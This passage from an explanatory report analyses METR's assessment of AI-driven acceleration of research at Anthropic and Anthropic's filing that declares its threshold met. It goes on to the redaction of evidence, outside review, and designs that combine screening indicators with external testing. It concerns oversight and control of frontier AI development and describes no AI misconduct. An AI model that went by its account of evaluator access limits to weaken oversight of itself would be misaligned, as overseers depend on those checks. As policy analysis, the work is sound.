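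METR also carried out a broader assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

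On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

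The metrics showed that progress had sped up, and they narrowed the dispute to whether the factor was slightly below or above 2. The metrics couldn't show which, because 2 was well inside the margin of error. People had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused and whether it would continue. Their judgment also let Anthropic act earlier than it could have on the metrics alone. A capability index rises only after researchers have finished the work behind a new model, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had recognised a past acceleration only after the fact.

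However, nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast behind the decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Election forecasters at least published numbers that could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic could give an outside evaluator a forecast of its capability index for a specific date and let the evaluator publish it after that date.

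### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers, which is a serious concern because faster progress elsewhere is part of the same risk. But the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's word. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't examine it and offer their own.

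Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the answer from released models either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's recent internal models. Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from some exceptions it noted.

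Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has redactions that prevent readers from assessing its conclusions. The reviewer sees an almost complete version and can publish criticism. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The company declared the threshold met because of future models, so it is unclear whether the review requirement applies to its current models.

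### Designs for joint use

A common proposal is to use a crude filter first, then tests, then expert review. This saves effort, but if the filter catches 70 per cent of dangerous models, even perfect tests and reviewers will catch only that 70 per cent.

It is better to examine a model when any one of several indicators flags it, and to require stronger evidence before imposing costly restrictions. Suppose a flag from any of the three independent indicators in the earlier example sends a model to outside testers, who recognise 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly condemn 10 per cent of harmless ones. This process catches 0.97 × 0.9, or about 88 per cent, of dangerous models, with false alarms on 0.27 × 0.1, or about 3 per cent, of harmless ones. Requiring two flags, without outside testing, gives about the same false-alarm rate but catches only 78 per cent of dangerous models. The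 testers must examine about 61 of 200 models, however, and the gain will largely disappear unless their methods avoid the indicators' weaknesses.

An outside evaluation as deep as METR's is expensive. A regulator could afford one for a handful of leading developers but not for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the regulator still needs indicators to decide where to look. The evaluator also needs access that the company can't withdraw. METR had to accept Anthropic's right to redact, whereas the European Commission has legal powers to examine models. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

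Any of these designs needs periodic revision, because tests saturate and the meaning of a compute threshold changes. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which would be a sensible interval for reviewing indicators too. Fixing the review dates in advance makes it harder to move a threshold just because a model has crossed it. A new threshold should apply only to models the developer has not yet tested, so that nobody can choose the threshold after seeing the score.

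### Does discretion invite delay?

Room for judgment lets a company put off an unwelcome decision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted in August that if a model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. Anthropic's record partly supports this worry, as nearly four months passed between mid-July, when METR thinks the company may have crossed its threshold, and the announcement in November.

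A strict numerical rule wouldn't necessarily have been faster. It would have required nothing in August, because a factor of 1.97 is below 2. Without the words "or expect", Anthropic might still be waiting for better data. But the company could have used the same discretion in August and didn't. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report, and the board normally learns of it afterwards.

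A better answer to the objection is that when the margin of error includes the threshold, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed until an outside reviewer agrees that it hasn't been. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have triggered this rule. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened its controls as soon as it could no longer rule out the Critical level. Delay would then hurt the developer, so it would have a reason to produce better evidence quickly.

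Such a rule would raise many false alarms. If the standard error of the estimate were 0.3, a company whose true acceleration was 1.5 would trigger it about 60 per cent of the time. That rate would be hard to justify if the rule triggered a ban on development, but it is easier to accept for the measures Anthropic plans at this threshold, such as comprehensive logs of its AI development work, ambitious security research and regular checks on how its models behave.
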